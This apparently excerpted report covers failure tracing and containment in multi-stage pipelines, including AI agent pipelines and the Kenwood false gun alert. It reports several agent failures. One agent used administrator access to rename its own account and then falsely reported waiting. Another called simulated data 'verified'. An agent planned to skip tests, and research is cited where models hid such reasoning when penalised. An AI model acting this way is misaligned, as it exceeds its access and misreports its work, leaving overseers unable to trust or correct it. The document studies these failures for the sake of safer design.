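| Failure mode and effects analysis | A list of parts and the ways each can fail | The effect of each failure, usually with a ranking |
| Fault propagation calculus | A rule for what each part does with each kind of bad input | The kinds of error that can reach each handoff |
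| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | The losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe commands and the situations that could lead to them |
| CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) | An accident and a diagram of who controlled what | Why each action made sense at the time, and what information was missing |

### Methods that start from faults

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

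In the railway example, suppose the signaller gets no warning about a person on the line. The detector may miss the person (10% of the time), the operator may wrongly cancel the alert (2%), or the message may get lost (1%). Any one of these is enough to stop the warning. If they are independent, the warning fails in 1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 12.7%, of cases. If the operator also watches the live video and spots half of the people the detector misses, an AND gate joins the two misses and the total falls to 7.8%.

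The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome. A lost message is a cut set by itself, so the railway has no backup for it. After an accident, an investigator can check each cut set against the record as a possible explanation.

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from the ways each part can fail to the effects of those failures. Many companies score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Water on the lens might score 9 × 2 × 2, and a slow control-room screen 3 × 4 × 3. Both come to 36, although only the first is likely to kill someone. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine.

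Malcolm Wallace, a computer scientist at the University of York, published a fault propagation calculus in 2005 that tracks how an error changes type between parts. The railway's detector might have the rule "wrong value in, nothing out", because it discards blurred frames. The recommendation software might have the rule "nothing in, late output", because it waits for the next frame. A wrong value at the camera would then reach the signaller as a late message.

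The calculation starts by assuming that every handoff carries only correct output. It then applies all the rules, adds any new types of error to the handoffs they can reach, and repeats until nothing new appears. It always finishes, even if the pipeline contains a loop, because there are only a few types of error and the calculation never removes one from a handoff. An investigator who finds a late message can apply the rules in reverse to list the upstream errors that could have caused it.

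The basic calculus shows what is possible but not how likely it is, and it depends on someone writing the rules correctly. The flight management system described earlier had a rule for missing airspeed but none for corrupted airspeed, so an analyst who copied its specification would have left out the same rule.

### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, developed STPA and CAST from a broader view of accidents. As she writes in the *STPA Handbook*, unsafe interactions between parts can cause an accident even if no part has failed. She also criticises fault trees and failure mode analysis as decades-old tools that assume accidents come from component failures. Analysts can include a misunderstanding between two people in a fault tree, but the method does little to prompt them to look for one.

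STPA treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst takes each command, such as "stop the trains", and asks when it would be unsafe:

- Nobody gives it while a person is on the track.
- Someone gives it when there is only a tarpaulin.
- Someone gives it after the train has passed.
- Someone lifts it while the person is still there.

The analyst then looks for situations that could lead to each of these. For example, a signaller might restart the trains because the last message was that the track was clear, when the camera had only stopped detecting the person.

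Investigators use CAST to ask similar questions after an accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents airline pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off in the dark from a runway at Lexington, Kentucky, that was too short for it.

Nelson listed each person's and organisation's safety responsibilities, unsafe actions, mistaken beliefs and circumstances. The crew believed they were on the right runway. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart still showed the old one. The crew also thought lights were out in many places, so a dark runway did not surprise them.

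The airline had received a notice about the construction by fax but left it out of the crew's flight papers, trusting that the airport's recorded broadcast would include it. The controller did not include all such notices there. The airport authority assumed that confused pilots would speak up, but had set up no channel for them to do so. Nelson's diagram marks these absent channels as missing feedback lines, which an investigator looking only for a broken part would have had no reason to draw.

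### Kenwood as a chain of events

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School can be drawn as a chain:

software flags an object → Omnilert's staff forward it → the principal reads the alert → the principal tells the school resource officer → the officer calls the precinct → police send officers → officers draw their guns

For each of the first six events, an investigator can ask whether officers would have drawn their guns without it. They probably wouldn't have in any of these cases, so someone could have prevented the outcome at any of the six points, but this test doesn't show which event was the cause.

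The chain is most useful for showing how much time each correction would have had. A clearer cancellation would have had 11 minutes to work before the principal reported the alert. If the dispatch time in the students' lawsuit is right, a status check by the dispatcher would have had only four minutes, and anyone trying to reach the officers after that would have had about two.

The chain leaves out the alert's cancellation and the police sergeant who helped with it, because the cancellation had no effect on what followed.

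### Kenwood as a control structure

A control structure includes everyone who could have changed the outcome, whether or not they did anything. Most of the beliefs in this table are inferences from what people did.

| Who | What they could do | What they believed | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| District leaders | Choose who receives alerts, and train them | People alerted "for awareness" would not act | Whether recipients understood their role |
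| District safety officials | Confirm or cancel the alert | The cancellation had ended the matter | Whether the principal had seen it |
| Police sergeant | Help cancel the alert and inform colleagues | There was no threat | That a new report had reached the precinct |
| Principal | Tell the school resource officer | There might be a gun | The cancellation, and a reply from safety staff |
| School resource officer | Call the precinct | There might be a gun | The alert's status |
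| Police dispatch | Send or recall officers | Someone had a weapon | That the report came from a cancelled alert |
| Responding officers | Decide how to approach | Someone had a weapon | The alert's status, and a look at the picture |

The table shows two routes to an armed response, one through the safety department and one from the principal through the resource officer to the precinct. Cancelling the alert blocked only the first route. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on the approach, treats poor coordination between controllers as a separate class of accident cause. Here, the sergeant knew that the alert was false while a dispatcher in the same police force was sending officers because of it.

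People may also have disagreed about the procedure. *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an early news story on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4, states that the principal "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. The Banner later reported that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. If the principal believed that protocol called for alerting the resource officer, the principal was trying to follow the rules. The inspector general also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and provided no individual training.

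The picture might have changed the officers' minds. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers looked at it after the search and concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. They already knew by then that Taki Allen was unarmed, so they might not have reached the same conclusion in the car.

The control structure identifies missing feedback but doesn't show timing. It gives equal space to a message that could have arrived 11 minutes early and one that would have had to arrive within two minutes, and it lists seven sets of missing information without ranking them. An investigator needs the chain of events to judge which repairs would have worked in time.

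### Correcting one stage and rerunning the rest

Both diagrams depend on judgments about what would have happened otherwise. In counterfactual tracing, an engineer tests these judgments by replacing one stage's output with the correct one, rerunning the later stages and checking whether the outcome changes. The neuroscience study did this by giving Codex and Claude Code correct upstream results.

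Suppose a train stopped because its detector reported a tarpaulin as a person. An engineer gives the detector a sharp picture of the same scene. If it still reports a person, cleaning the lens would not have prevented the error. The engineer then changes the detector's label to "tarpaulin". If the train now keeps moving, the detector made a primary error and the later stages can handle a correct label.

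Correcting a stage's output can prevent a failure even if the error began earlier. Changing the operator's confirmation to a cancellation would also keep the train moving, although the operator did not create the false alert. To locate the origin, the engineer has to find the first stage that produces a wrong output from a correct input.

The method can mislead when two stages are at fault:

| How the faults combine | Correct only the first | Correct only the second | Likely wrong conclusion |
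|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Outcome still wrong | Outcome still wrong | Neither fault matters |
| Both are necessary | Outcome right | Outcome right | The fault tested first is the only cause |

The operator might wrongly cancel a true alert while the contact list also has the wrong number for the signaller. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the signaller without a warning. Testing pairs of corrections would reveal that both need correcting, but a seven-stage pipeline has 21 pairs to test.

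Developers have had a similar problem in training AI models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes might have contributed to the flattery when combined.

Random variation also makes failures harder to trace, because even fault-free runs of the same task can end differently, as they often did in Kraishan's experiment. If an uncorrected pipeline gets a case right in 40% of reruns by chance, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction made the difference. Five successes out of five would be stronger evidence, since they would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

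Investigators can't rerun a person's decision. The Kenwood principal can't receive that alert again without knowing how it ended. The district could send simulated alerts to other principals and count how many miss the cancellation. This test would measure how common the mistake is, but not what this principal would have done with a clearer message. Replaying a crash also requires assumptions about people outside the system. Volvo had to assume how the woman in Tempe would have moved, which is presumably why it simulated 20 variations.

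### Where the errors began in 95 failed agent runs

The first visible sign of an error can appear long after the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the log might conclude that Alex was slow to answer.

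The researchers examined 95 failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents worked together. Most tasks involved answering questions, often by searching the web, and a few involved programming. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each complete log and identified the earliest error that led to the failure, the points where agents reused the wrong information, and the final symptom.

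A median of 5 recorded steps separated a failure's origin from its symptom, with a range of 2 to 8. Recorded steps include only the points where the wrong information was passed on or reused, so they leave out much of the log. In the 88 runs with numbered log steps, the median distance was 5.5 log steps, but the average was 17.9 and the longest was 126. The median also varied by system, from 5 log steps in one to 18 in another.

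| How the error began | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or check | 26% |
| A misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| A coordination fault between agents | 8% |
| A fault in a tool or connection | 7% |
| Defective instructions | 4% |
| A fault in an outside system | 1% |

Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final symptom appeared. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

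The sample includes only failures, so these figures don't show that agents ignore contradictory evidence 88% of the time. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered would often have succeeded, which would have excluded them from the sample. Accident reports have the same bias because they leave out cases in which a principal sees a cancellation and puts the phone away.

The study also shows that a failure's symptoms can be misleading about its cause. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the runs, but their errors began in five different ways, including wrong decisions, fabrications and garbled handoffs. A better checker would need different information for each kind.

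For 88 of the 95 runs, people had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The researchers traced the failure's origin to the same step in 40 of these runs, to an earlier step in 37 and to a later one in 11. When the origin was earlier, it was usually because a plan already contained the false assumption that the agents later acted on. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have been enough.

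A text search of the original logs found a more serious mistake in assigning blame. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the existing labels listed an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of the failure. This is the study's most reliable finding because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

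A person needs to check the other results. The researchers did not measure how closely Claude's annotations would match a person's, and they did not choose the runs at random. They also judged from the logs which safeguards could have caught each error, and did not rerun any task to test this.

The median of 5 is a poor guide to other kinds of pipeline. The logs contain no people, and in 92 runs the agents took no action that affected a shared or outside system. Agents can also return to an old belief many times, while a school alert normally passes through each stage once. The more useful lesson for an investigator is to read back past the first suspicious step, because the belief behind it may have formed earlier.

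### What investigators need from AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors are choices in the agent's development and design, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors arise from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and they are closest to the harm.

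The agent that waited for Alex Turner illustrates all three. It had no effective rule for giving up, which is a system factor. It was logged in as an administrator, so it could rename accounts, which is a contextual factor. It then treated its question to Alex as delivered, which is a cognitive error. Different people could fix these problems. For example, the agent's developer could add a stopping rule, and the company could give the agent an ordinary account.

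Each possible cause requires its own evidence. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack these, partly because reporting is voluntary and prompts or browsing histories can be private. Their proposal therefore separates what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep and give investigators on request.

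An agent's written reasoning can reveal its plan. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote down its strategy for skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising models for such reasoning led them to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions before relying on it.

### Auditing components and suppliers together

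Investigators may also need evidence from several companies. One company may supply the language model, another the safety filter and a third the finished product, and each usually sees only the part it manages. Neumann and Singh want audits to test components in combination and to follow the organisations that control them.

They distinguish this from the two usual kinds of audit. An audit of the model alone leaves out the instructions, databases and filters that others add later. An audit of the finished product may reveal a harmful result without showing which part produced it. At Kenwood, an audit of Omnilert's detector would have ended with a false alarm that the district's reviewers caught, and an audit of the police response would have begun with a report of a weapon, so neither would have covered the handoff between the school and the precinct.

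A combined audit is harder to carry out. If a product has five components and each has four versions in use, there are 1,024 possible combinations. AI agents may choose their tools during a task, so the chain can change from one run to the next. Detailed disclosure could also help attackers, for example by revealing the instructions that keep a model safe.

Neumann and Singh offer research directions rather than a finished audit procedure. They suggest tracking data as it passes between components and testing different configurations. Auditors could start with the combinations customers use most, or with handoffs where a mistake could injure someone. They would still need contracts or laws that require each supplier to provide its part of the record.

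### One root cause or the whole system

Naming a single root cause gives an organisation something definite to fix, and a short finding is easier to act on than a diagram of twenty contributing factors. For example, Uber's rule for discarding an object's earlier positions was a specific defect that engineers could correct without first reforming the company's safety culture.

It is hard to decide where to stop when tracing a failure back. At Kenwood, an investigator could choose the position of Allen's hand, the forwarded alert, the text-message format or the principal's failure to see the cancellation as the cause. MIT OpenCourseWare calls the appeal of a single answer "root cause seduction". Looking for a single cause gives an illusion of control and usually leads to the operator or a technical fault, so the organisation fixes the symptom and has the same accident again.

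About 16,000 US railway workers died while coupling trains in one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*. Managers blamed the workers' mistakes, but the death rate fell after the government outlawed coupling by hand. Hospitals may be repeating the managers' error. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) finds that hospitals' incident analyses often focus on mistakes by frontline staff.

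When an analysis describes the whole system, the evidence generally becomes weaker for factors further from the accident. The Comair analysis, for example, extends to the airline's bankruptcy and the controllers' overtime budget. These may have mattered, but nobody can rerun the flight without them to check. A long list of factors can hide this difference in evidence if it gives them all equal weight.

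Critics also object that if everyone contributed to a failure, nobody is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. The statements after Kenwood show why it worries people. The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said its system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. All three statements could be true and still leave Allen with no one to hold to account.

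Leveson wants accident models to go beyond assigning blame, and the MIT course leaves blame to the courts. Separating learning from blame helps if people speak more openly when they don't expect punishment. The separation is hard to maintain in practice because lawyers want the same logs and witnesses. US law partly protects it by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of civil suits for damages.

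This criticism applies less to CAST than to a vague finding of "system failure", because CAST begins by listing each party's safety responsibilities. At Kenwood, the district chose who received alerts, Omnilert designed the cancellation message, and the police controlled dispatch. Each could have fixed its own part without accepting blame for the whole event. Listing responsibilities doesn't ensure that anyone carries them out, so the NTSB addresses its safety recommendations to particular organisations and tracks their responses. An investigator could do the same for each missing feedback line at Kenwood.

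## Measures that stop an error from spreading

Containment measures deal with errors that get past a sensor or detector. Some make a later stage less likely to accept a wrong input, and others make a mistake easier to undo. Each also takes time, discards some correct information or adds work, so the pipeline with the most safeguards isn't necessarily the safest.

### Passing on doubt

If each reading comes with its score, the next stage can give weak evidence less weight instead of accepting or discarding it outright.

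Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) tested ways to limit the effect of wrong records in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, using invented data about 400 materials. They planted errors in 15% of the records and trained models to predict a property of other materials. The errors made the predictions about a third less accurate. Giving suspicious records less weight removed about four-fifths of that loss. Removing suspicious records, and repairing those that were clearly off by a factor of ten, recovered about nine-tenths. But removal can also discard correct records of exceptional materials, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

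The main cost falls on the receiving stage, which needs a rule for using the score.

### Withholding a value that has no support

A stage can also withhold a value it can't support, so that a plausible but wrong number never reaches stages that can't check it. Manoj and colleagues built a data pipeline on this rule. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read scientific papers and collect measurements of how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Automatic checks then accept each value, reject it or hold it for human review, and record the reason. For example, they stop a number that doesn't appear verbatim in the paper.

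In the latest run, the software extracted 816 values from 43 papers. The checks accepted 414, held 215 and rejected 187. The 402 values held or rejected included 137 that were outside the subject of the database rather than wrong.

The researchers then compared 112 accepted values, all from three papers, with a reference set that people had compiled. Only 64 matched it in every respect, and 30 (27%) were clearly defective. The other 18 differed from the reference set or were missing from it, but were not clearly wrong.

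Further checks, which did not use the reference, flagged 29 of the 112 values, including 21 defective values and 5 correct ones. Withholding all 29 would have left 83 values, at least 9 of them (11%) defective. Most of those 9 were correct numbers under the wrong label, an error that a check of a single record can't catch if the crystal could have that label. The three papers were old and dense, and one was a scan, so Manoj and colleagues describe the audit as a stress test and expect fewer defects in a typical modern paper.

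Withholding values also reduces coverage. The pipeline's output contained only 48% of the 303 values that people had read from 16 papers. The checks were probably not the only reason, because the software also overlooked or misread values before the checks began.

Missing data can cause new errors too. Kaynar and colleagues found that language models sometimes make up an answer when a tool returns only part of the data. A stage that withholds a value should therefore send a message such as "withheld, unit unclear" instead of nothing. The next stage needs a rule for handling that message, which in a car might be to slow down.

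### Checking against an independent source

A second source can expose a wrong value that looks reasonable by itself. In one of the three papers, the pipeline had stored a coefficient for a crystal as 10.73, but two other measurements of the same crystal implied a value of about 103. The software had kept the number but attached the wrong unit, which made the value ten times too small.

Counting how many reports agree is less reliable. In the invented data, comparing reports of the same material caught 58% of the errors and rarely flagged a correct value, but it caught no errors for materials with only one or two reports. It can also fail when several papers copy the same mistake, because the wrong value may then be the majority.

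Two sources should count as independent only if neither took its value from the other and they have no common cause of failure. A second source that meets this standard is usually harder to get. For example, testing blood from an artery takes longer and hurts more than clipping another oximeter to the patient's finger.

### Letting the receiving stage ask

A stage that receives an unclear message often has to guess what it means. Asking for clarification first can stop an omission or ambiguity from becoming an error. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk to ask such questions when language-model agents pass work to one another.

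AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask for clarification, which agent to ask and what to ask. The researchers trained it first on examples from a stronger model, then by trial and error. In the second stage, they rewarded correct final answers and questions that settled a problem, and penalised repeated questions.

They based the design on 824 logs of agents working together, in which they found four types of handoff error:

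| Error | Share of errors in the logs | Share that one question resolved in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| A message leaves out something necessary | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| A message contains a wrong value, fact or format | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Two agents use the same name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| The task goes to an agent that can't do it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

"Resolved" here means that no further question seemed necessary, which doesn't guarantee that the answer was right.

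Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. It raised the systems' average scores by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 4.69 points comes from using the much larger GPT-5 to ask the questions. On one mathematics test, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% to the running time and 34% to the cost.

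Asking more questions did not always help. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking too often, one system became slower and its programming score fell by 2.2 points.

These tests used language-model agents but no sensors. An agent can explain what it meant by a number, but a camera can only take another picture, and a biased sensor will probably repeat its error. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that asking questions can't remove errors that arise inside an agent. In a pipeline with people, the time spent waiting for an answer matters too. A remote assistant who is unsure about a school bus could ask for another camera view, provided the car stays stopped until it arrives.

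### Checking early and keeping the original evidence

Errors become harder to find as later stages build on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) showed this with four language-model agents that reported on company accounts by extracting figures, calculating changes, writing a report and reviewing it, in that order. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the extraction stage. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures, found 72.0% of the errors at that point but only 50.9% in the final report.

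In a separate experiment, the researchers used an automatic checker that compared the figures with reference data:

| Where the checker ran | Planted errors still in the final report |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% |
| After the final stage | 58.4% |
| At every handoff | 16.2% |

The check at the first handoff did most of the work. It caught 75.4% of the errors, compared with 10.7% at the last handoff.

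This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the final check could only report an error, while the handoff checks could send a correction to the next agent. A fairer test would let the final check return the report to an earlier stage. The checker also had reference data, which pipelines in ordinary use often lack.

Giving later stages the original evidence also keeps them from depending entirely on the previous stage. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a four-stage pipeline 120 mathematics problems and planted a wrong answer in the first stage's output. Showing the original problem to the three later stages raised accuracy by 23 to 39 percentage points, depending on the language model.

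With a planted error, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from about 21% to 53% when only the second stage was given the problem, and to 60% when all three later stages were. But giving them the problem also raised accuracy from 57% to 87% when there was no planted error, so much of the benefit came from restoring information that the pipeline should not have removed. Passing on all the earlier messages instead also passed on the planted error.

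The same model got 83% right when it received the problem without a pipeline. Removing an unnecessary handoff may therefore take less effort than protecting it.

People also have to use the evidence they receive. If there is time, a dispatcher could require someone to look at an alert's picture before officers approach.

### One person in charge of each alert

An alert with several recipients can go unanswered because each of them expects someone else to deal with it. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, a review of hospital practice, describes a trial in which two clinicians were notified of each abnormal test result. Follow-up became less common because each clinician thought the other would do it. Follow-up improved when the radiologist also reported the result verbally, for example by phone.

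Giving one named person the authority to decide on each alert prevents reviewers from assuming that someone else will answer it. Several reviewers can still receive an urgent alert, as long as the message names the person who has to answer and shows the others whether that person has answered.

An alert also has to go to the right person. In *Push notifications for critical labs results*, laboratory staff often attributed late calls to having reached the wrong clinician or waiting for someone to call back. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* describes software that sends an alarm to the patient's assigned nurse and alerts the nursing station if nobody responds within 20 seconds. The software had no way to transfer responsibility, so nurses sometimes handed their work phone to a colleague before a task they couldn't interrupt. The colleague could then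 answer, but the software presumably still listed the original nurse as responsible.

### Acknowledgement, expiry and cancellation

Requiring an acknowledgement lets the sender see which messages may need a second attempt. In the hospital studied in *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, clinicians acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within 24 hours. Automatic text messages made no significant difference to how long acknowledgement took. A request for acknowledgement therefore needs a deadline and someone else to contact if no acknowledgement arrives by then.

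An acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone has acted. In *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, a study of two Chinese hospitals, a laboratory worker says, "Calling is easy; closing the loop is hard." The person who answers the call may misunderstand the result or lack the authority to treat the patient. The sender needs to know who has accepted the task, and later whether that person has completed it.

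An expiry time prevents people from acting on an old alert as if it were new. At Kenwood, the principal reported the alert 13 minutes after Omnilert sent it. If the message had changed to "check status before acting" after five minutes, the principal might have waited for an answer from the safety staff.

Letting an alert expire is dangerous if the problem it reported is unresolved. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) tested software that watches care-home residents on video and sends an alert to the most suitable nurse. The software discards alerts that would take too long to process. But a resident who has fallen still needs help, even if no nurse could have arrived in time to prevent the fall. An expired alert about a person in danger should go to someone else.

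That test covered 28 residents and four nurses for a week. The software reduced the average number of alerts per nurse to 27.5% of what it would have been if every nurse had received every alert. Sending each alert to only one of the four nurses would have reduced the average to 25%, so most of the reduction could have come from routing alone. Nahid and colleagues call their work a feasibility study.

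A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, and each of them should have to acknowledge it. At Kenwood, the safety staff would then have had about 11 minutes to notice that the principal hadn't acknowledged the cancellation and to phone. The hospital studies support this measure only indirectly, because they deal with results that require action, not withdrawn alerts.

If the county had 12 false alerts a day, as the students' lawyer claims, and 15 people received each one, they would have to acknowledge cancellations a total of 180 times a day. Many would probably start tapping the button without reading. A shorter list of recipients would reduce the work.

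### Holding an action until the evidence agrees

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to resolve conflicting evidence. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, designed a system that does this for people with dementia who live at home.

One example is a medication device that has no record of a scheduled dose. The patient may have missed the dose or taken it elsewhere, or the device may be faulty. The system can send a reminder if the care plan allows it. It needs a named person's approval before asking a professional for a review, and it can never change the medication by itself.

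A language model would propose each action, but fixed rules would determine whether the software may carry it out. The rules would check that the patient's consent is current, that the recipient may receive the information, that any necessary approval has been given and that the data are good enough. If any check failed, the software couldn't take the action, however useful the model predicted it would be.

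When evidence about a sudden illness conflicts, the system passes the case to a person. If the evidence meets emergency criteria that the care service has set in advance, the system uses an approved emergency route instead, because waiting for certainty could also kill the patient.

Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted cases, each with a required result. The cases included a withdrawn consent, a repeated alert and a service that didn't respond. The full system passed all 18. A simple system that turned each event directly into an action passed 2, and a planner with no memory or rules passed 1. The researchers then removed one part of the full system at a time:

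| Part removed | Where the failure appeared | Cases passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for outdated information | Before the decision | 16 | The system accepted two outdated instructions |
| Current consent and recipients' roles | Decision | 16 | It tried to contact a relative after the patient had withdrawn consent, and to send information to the wrong person |
| Rules on permitted actions | Decision | 13 | It attempted five forbidden actions |
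| Memory of past events | Action | 17 | It repeated a location check |
| List of unfinished tasks | After the action | 12 | It lost all six tasks that should have stayed open |
| Record of outcomes | After the action | 12 | It couldn't close any of five completed tasks, and it repeated a finished one |

Only two of the six removals led to forbidden actions. A test that counted only those actions would have missed the outdated instructions, the repeated work and the lost tasks.

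The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in real care. Medda and Gong wrote the cases from the same requirements as the system, so the cases were likely to include the problems it could handle. The two simpler systems lacked most of the features the cases required. Medda and Gong also fixed the proposed actions in advance and simulated the outside services, so they did not test a language model's judgment, a slow network or a carer's response, and no patients took part. They acknowledge these limits and claim only that the software follows its own rules.

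Whether to hold an action for another check depends on how much harm the delay could do. In the earlier school-district example, reviewers confirmed 8 correct and 20 false weapon alerts. Suppose holding the police call for one more check would stop half of the false calls and none of the correct ones. The check would prevent 10 mistaken police responses and delay 8 necessary ones. It would be worthwhile if delaying a necessary response did less than 1.25 times as much harm as sending police by mistake. A ten-second look at the picture might meet that condition, but a ten-minute search for another camera probably would not.

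### Correcting every copy

If each system records where it sends an entry, a hospital that removes a false diagnosis can notify everyone who received it.

Some recipients will have used the wrong entry in their own calculations. In an example from Singh and Pawar, one agent reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the next calculates an 8.3% increase, and another attributes the increase to supply problems. Correcting only the first number would leave a false percentage and an explanation for an increase that didn't happen, so the software would also have to redo both later steps.

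An agent may receive a correction and still not pass it on. In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7%) where Singh and Pawar's handoff checks caught a planted figure, the next agent omitted the wrong number but did not include the right one. A recipient should therefore confirm what the entry now contains as well as that a correction arrived.

Old copies can also overwrite a correction. Medda and Gong's system prevents this by numbering each version of the care record and rejecting or reconciling any change based on an earlier version. In a hospital, this would stop an old copy of the diagnosis from replacing the corrected one.

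These measures require suppliers to share lists of recipients, which may reveal private information. A wrong correction would also spread as efficiently as a right one. Manoj and colleagues reduce this risk by storing a proposed repair next to the original value, so that someone can later reverse the change.

### When a safeguard adds risk

A delay can remove false alarms and still make a system more dangerous, as Uber's one-second pause in braking could. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* estimated the effect of different alarm settings from monitoring data on 3,430 hospital patients. With an alarm limit of 85% blood oxygen, waiting 40 seconds instead of 20 reduced the expected alarms by 44%, from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 83% while keeping the 20-second delay reduced them to 1.9.

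These figures don't show how many of the missing alarms were false. The longer delay makes the alarm sound 20 seconds later for every patient with a lasting problem, and with the lower limit, no alarm sounds for a patient whose reading stays at 84%.

Alarm fatigue can lead people to switch a safeguard off. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes a children's unit where false alarms led nurses to ignore the monitors, change the limits or turn the alarm off. The monitors could then miss an emergency that they would have caught at their original settings. Before adding an alert, designers should estimate how many alerts each person will receive in a shift.

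False reassurance is harder to notice because nobody complains about it. The label "accepted" in Manoj and colleagues' database could lead a user to trust a value more than if it came straight from the software, although 27% of the accepted values in the audit were defective. A more useful label would list the checks the value had passed.

A report that reads well can also reassure people when its figures are wrong. Singh and Pawar rated the consistency of their agents' reports from 1 to 5. Reports checked only at the end scored 4.44 despite having far more wrong figures than those checked at every handoff, which scored 3.93. The lower score was partly due to gaps left by the corrections.

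### Testing the whole chain before use

Testing each stage separately can miss errors that arise between stages. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) examines software that first selects a chart on a crowded screen and then finds an item within it. The first stage passed its own test in 376 cases, but the final result was wrong in 150 of them (40%).

In 135 of those cases, the second stage also failed when it received the correct chart, so testing that stage separately would have revealed the problem. In the other 15, both stages passed their separate tests but the pipeline still failed, probably because the first test measured how well the selected area overlapped the chart without checking that the area contained the item. Conversely, the final result was right in 14 of the 38 cases in which the first stage failed its test.

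For fault injection in a whole pipeline, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing or corrupting one stage's output and checking whether the pipeline can go back to an earlier stage for more information. For a school weapon alert, a full test could have these steps:

1. Run the system with no planted faults, to find out how often it goes wrong anyway.
2. Plant one fault at a time at each handoff, such as a false detection, a missing picture or a late message.
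3. Cancel some alerts, and make a reviewer or a phone network unavailable.
4. Turn off each safeguard in turn, then combine faults that could occur together.
5. Record the final action, how long the correction took, who still believed the alert and what the record says.

Tests also need to vary the order of events. A cancellation may work if it arrives before the principal opens the alert but fail if it arrives while the principal is enlarging the picture.

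The test must not cause an armed response. A school could inform the police in advance, then use its real alert software and staff but send the final message to a separate test line. People who know about a test may behave more carefully than usual, so the results would probably be somewhat optimistic. Testing staff without warning would be more realistic, but someone might call the police on another phone.

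A small number of successful tests is weak evidence that failures are rare. Even if Medda and Gong's 18 cases had been a random sample of real ones, 18 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 random cases without a failure, and above 0.1% about 3,000. Software can run 3,000 cases overnight, but a school can't ask its principal to respond to that many practice alerts.

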